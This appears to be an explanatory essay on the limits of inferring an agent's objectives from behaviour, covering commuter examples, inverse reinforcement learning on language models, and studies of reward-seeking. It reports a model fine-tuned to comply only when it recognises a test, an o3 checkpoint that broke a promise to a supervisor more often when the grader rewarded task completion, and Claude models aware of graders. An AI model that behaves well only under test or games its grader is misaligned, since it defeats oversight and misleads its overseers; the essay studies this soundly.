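This problem is different from instability, which arises even when the observer has settled on an almost correct model of choice. This problem arises even when the observer knows the behaviour perfectly. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't solve it, because a planner that simply outputs the agent's behaviour can do so in every environment.

Attempts to solve either problem can make the other worse. Suppose a commuter takes the river road on 60 per cent of mornings. Under Boltzmann choice with β = 1, the inferred difference in reward between the roads is log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. But part of this figure could come from habit, which makes her more likely to take a road without making her like it more.

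| Largest effect of habit that the observer allows | River reward minus town reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 |
| 0.1 | 0.31 to 0.51 |
| 0.5 | −0.09 to 0.91 |
| unlimited | anything |

If the observer allows too little for habit, the commuter's true value may lie outside the range, but allowing too much makes the range too wide to show which road she prefers. The observer can't work out the right allowance from her record, because the record determines only the sum of habit and preference. If she takes the river road on 50.1 per cent of mornings, allowing for a habit effect of 0.005 is enough to hide which road she prefers.

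### Is there a true objective to miss?

The claim that small errors can lead to a badly wrong objective rests on worst cases. Work by Hong and colleagues suggests that the error in the inferred objective can stay small when the observer has only a few numbers to infer. This is less reassuring for anyone hoping to infer all of a person's values, since nobody can list in advance what those might include.

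More fundamentally, a person may have no single true objective. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the values people report depend on the order of the questions. In another study, researchers argued with participants about which choices between gambles were rational, and some participants changed their minds. If a person's values depend on such accidents, it may make no sense to ask how far an inferred objective is from the true one.

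But even if several answers are acceptable, others can still be wrong. A commuter may have no fixed view of how many minutes a pleasant drive is worth and still be certain that she doesn't enjoy traffic jams. The observer could then aim for an objective close to any of the acceptable ones. This is easier, but instability still matters. If the commuter has no settled preference between two roads, an observer who infers a firm preference from one extra trip is wrong, whichever road it favours.

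### Is copying enough?

A machine could also avoid the problem by copying what people do instead of pursuing an inferred objective. A small error in the observed behaviour then causes only a small error in the copy at first, although such errors can add up over time. For familiar tasks that people already do well, this is a strong reason not to worry about their true objectives.

According to Armstrong and Mindermann, copying is not enough when the machine has to outperform people, when it has to work in new environments, or when people need to understand what it is trying to do. If someone walks to a café without knowing that it has closed, a perfect copy of them would do the same. If a commuter has never faced a train strike, her record contains no behaviour to copy when one happens.

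Copying an AI system's behaviour also doesn't help anyone judge whether the system is safe, because that requires predicting what it will do in situations where nobody has watched it.

### Predicting an AI system in a new setting

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an AI system's behaviour in one setting reveals about its choices in another. In their main results, they make the observer's task easier than usual by assuming that the observer knows what outcome the system is trying to achieve and that the system always makes the choice it expects to be best. They also assume that the system knows the effects of its choices in the original setting and that the observer has seen the results of every choice there. The observer still doesn't know the system's world model, its picture of the causes behind those results.

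In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B for two groups of patients:

| Blood pressure | Share of patients | Do well on A | Do well on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 per cent | 50 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Low | 60 per cent | 33 per cent | 33 per cent |

Now suppose doctors use the AI for patients who also take a drug that gives everyone high blood pressure. Patients who would have had high blood pressure anyway respond as before. But the record doesn't show how the other 60 per cent would respond, and the AI may believe that anywhere from none to all of them would do well on each treatment. So it may expect A to work for anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent of all patients, and B for anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. The success rate it expects for B could be up to 80 percentage points higher than for A, or up to 40 points lower, so the observer can't rule out either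 choice. If more than two thirds of patients had high blood pressure without the drug, and the success rates in that group were the same, the observer could rule out the AI choosing A.

The range widens if the AI pursues its own idea of health instead of the recorded outcome. Suppose the AI's own measure is good in at least 90 per cent of the cases where the recorded outcome is good. The AI could then prefer B by up to 82 points or A by up to 64. If the observer doesn't know how the two measures are related, the record provides no information about what the AI will choose. The same is true if the observer and the AI know that something about patients' blood pressure has changed but don't know what.

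The observer knows exactly how the AI behaves in the original setting, so these limits don't come from measurement error. They apply equally to someone who wants to copy the AI. Data from additional settings or knowledge of how the relevant causes work can narrow the range.

### Tests that a system can recognise

An AI system may also behave differently because someone is testing it. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers systems that can respond to signs of a test, such as the style of the questions. Suppose one system always follows the rules, and another follows them only when it detects such signs. If every test contains these signs, both systems produce the same results, and no analysis of those results can distinguish the two, even with more tests of the same kind.

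This follows almost directly from the assumptions, so the important question is whether real systems can behave this way. Santos-Grueiro fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when the prompt made clear that it was a test. The model behaved differently when the prompt only implied that it was a test. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can produce such a system, but it doesn't show that systems commonly develop this way by accident.

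Santos-Grueiro stresses that tests are still useful for finding failures. Developers can also make tests more realistic or examine samples of real use. These measures help to the extent that the system can't tell when it is being checked.

### Reconstructing the rewards of language models

Several studies have applied inverse reinforcement learning to language models whose training reward the researchers knew. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text, using rewards from a toxicity classifier. They then paired non-toxic text from each trained model with toxic text from before the training, and looked for a reward function that scored the non-toxic text higher.

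On 500 test sentences, the inferred rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger one, slightly better than the classifier that supplied the true reward used in training. An inferred reward that labels text more accurately than the true reward must differ from it, so high accuracy does not show that the method recovered the true reward.

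For the smaller model, eight versions of the inferred reward performed similarly well but gave quite different scores to the same text. Some penalised toxic text heavily, while others gave large rewards to non-toxic text. Only one reward had trained the model, though Joselowitz and colleagues see the variety as a strength because each version might reflect a different human preference. Some of the differences may be harmless if they only raise or lower every score by the same amount.

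Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, measured the distance to the true reward directly. They collected 20,000 pairs of outputs for each model family. Their method gives extra weight to "failures", pairs that the inferred reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. The table compares three versions that assume maximum entropy. F1 measures how well the inferred reward classifies text, and a perfect score is 1. Their version of STARC runs from 0 to 2.

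| Method | F1 | STARC distance from the true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures, found from the inferred scores | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Extra weight on failures, found with the help of true labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |

The version that classified text best was further from the true reward than the standard method. (In the paper's text, this version has the smallest distance, but the figures contradict this.) As in the study of walking, the best-fitting explanation was not the most accurate.

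An inferred reward can be useful without being accurate. When Patel and colleagues retrained a model using inferred rewards, about 6 per cent of its outputs were toxic with their method and 9 per cent with the standard one, compared with 4 per cent for the true reward.

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel et al., 2025) infers a probability distribution over reward functions instead of a single reward function. It adds the data in batches and checks whether the distribution narrows. If the distribution widens, the new data may conflict with the old, or the assumed form of the reward may be wrong. A distribution is more informative than a single answer, but a narrow one can still exclude the true reward function.

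All three studies compare the inferred reward with the reward used to train the model. But a model may have learned to pursue something else that earned the same reward.

### Changing what a model believes

During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. A model that wants to please the grader behaves exactly like one that wants to do what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what they intend. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish these motives in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by changing what the model believes about the grader.

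Researchers train two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another, while the other copy's documents swap these preferences. The documents describe only what each party wants, not how AI models behave, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then do the same programming tasks. If each uses the style that the grader prefers in its documents, the model is following the grader.

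The documents have to describe two parties with opposing preferences. In early trials, the researchers described the preferences of only one party, and the models inferred that the party they cared about would want the same thing. The researchers also avoided stating the preferences in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise the test.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party: the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which party each model was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing model slightly favoured the grader over users. The researchers attribute this to the model rather than the method, partly because that model's training had been the least effective.

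They then applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run without safety training. In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set reversed the two preferences.

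| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Late in training | 87 per cent | 9 per cent |

Comparing the two columns shows that the later version's honesty depended much more on what it believed the grader wanted. An observer who saw only the last column would miss this and conclude that the later version was more honest. The intervention makes different objectives lead to different behaviour, as the train strike did for the two commuters.

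The method compares only the parties that the researchers name, so the model might care more about something else. It also can't show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to another goal, such as avoiding changes to itself. Training on the documents might alter more than the model's beliefs, and if behaviour doesn't change, the model may not have adopted the new beliefs. The finding that o3 became more sensitive to the grader comes from a single training run.

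The results also apply only to the kinds of task the researchers tested. Højmark and colleagues suggest that a model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary conversation but the grader in programming tasks. A single objective may therefore describe an AI system poorly, as it would a person.

### Looking inside the agent

Armstrong and Mindermann use a game of poker to illustrate what evidence from inside an agent could add. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls his bet, so the player with the better hand wins the money. She may want the money and have calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by letting him win, having concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. These objectives are opposite, but both lead her to call.

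If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's behaviour, and whether it calls when that chance is high or when it is low. But this works only if the observer knows what each part of the program represents. A variable called "chance of winning" might store something else, and the parts of a brain or a neural network aren't labelled.

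Researchers have begun to identify some of these parts in language models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's reports on its Claude models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 per cent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers could tell from internal activity which tasks were easier to cheat on and which were harder. When they counteracted the model's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward.

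Such evidence could fill some of the gaps that behaviour leaves. It might show whether a system has recognised a test, or what a medical AI believes about patients it has not yet treated. Santos-Grueiro argues that verifying a system's objectives requires information beyond its inputs and outputs. But researchers usually work out what an internal signal represents by comparing it with the system's inputs and behaviour. A signal that seems to represent the grader in training might actually represent any authority, and an observer who relies on it could then still be wrong about whom the system is trying to please.
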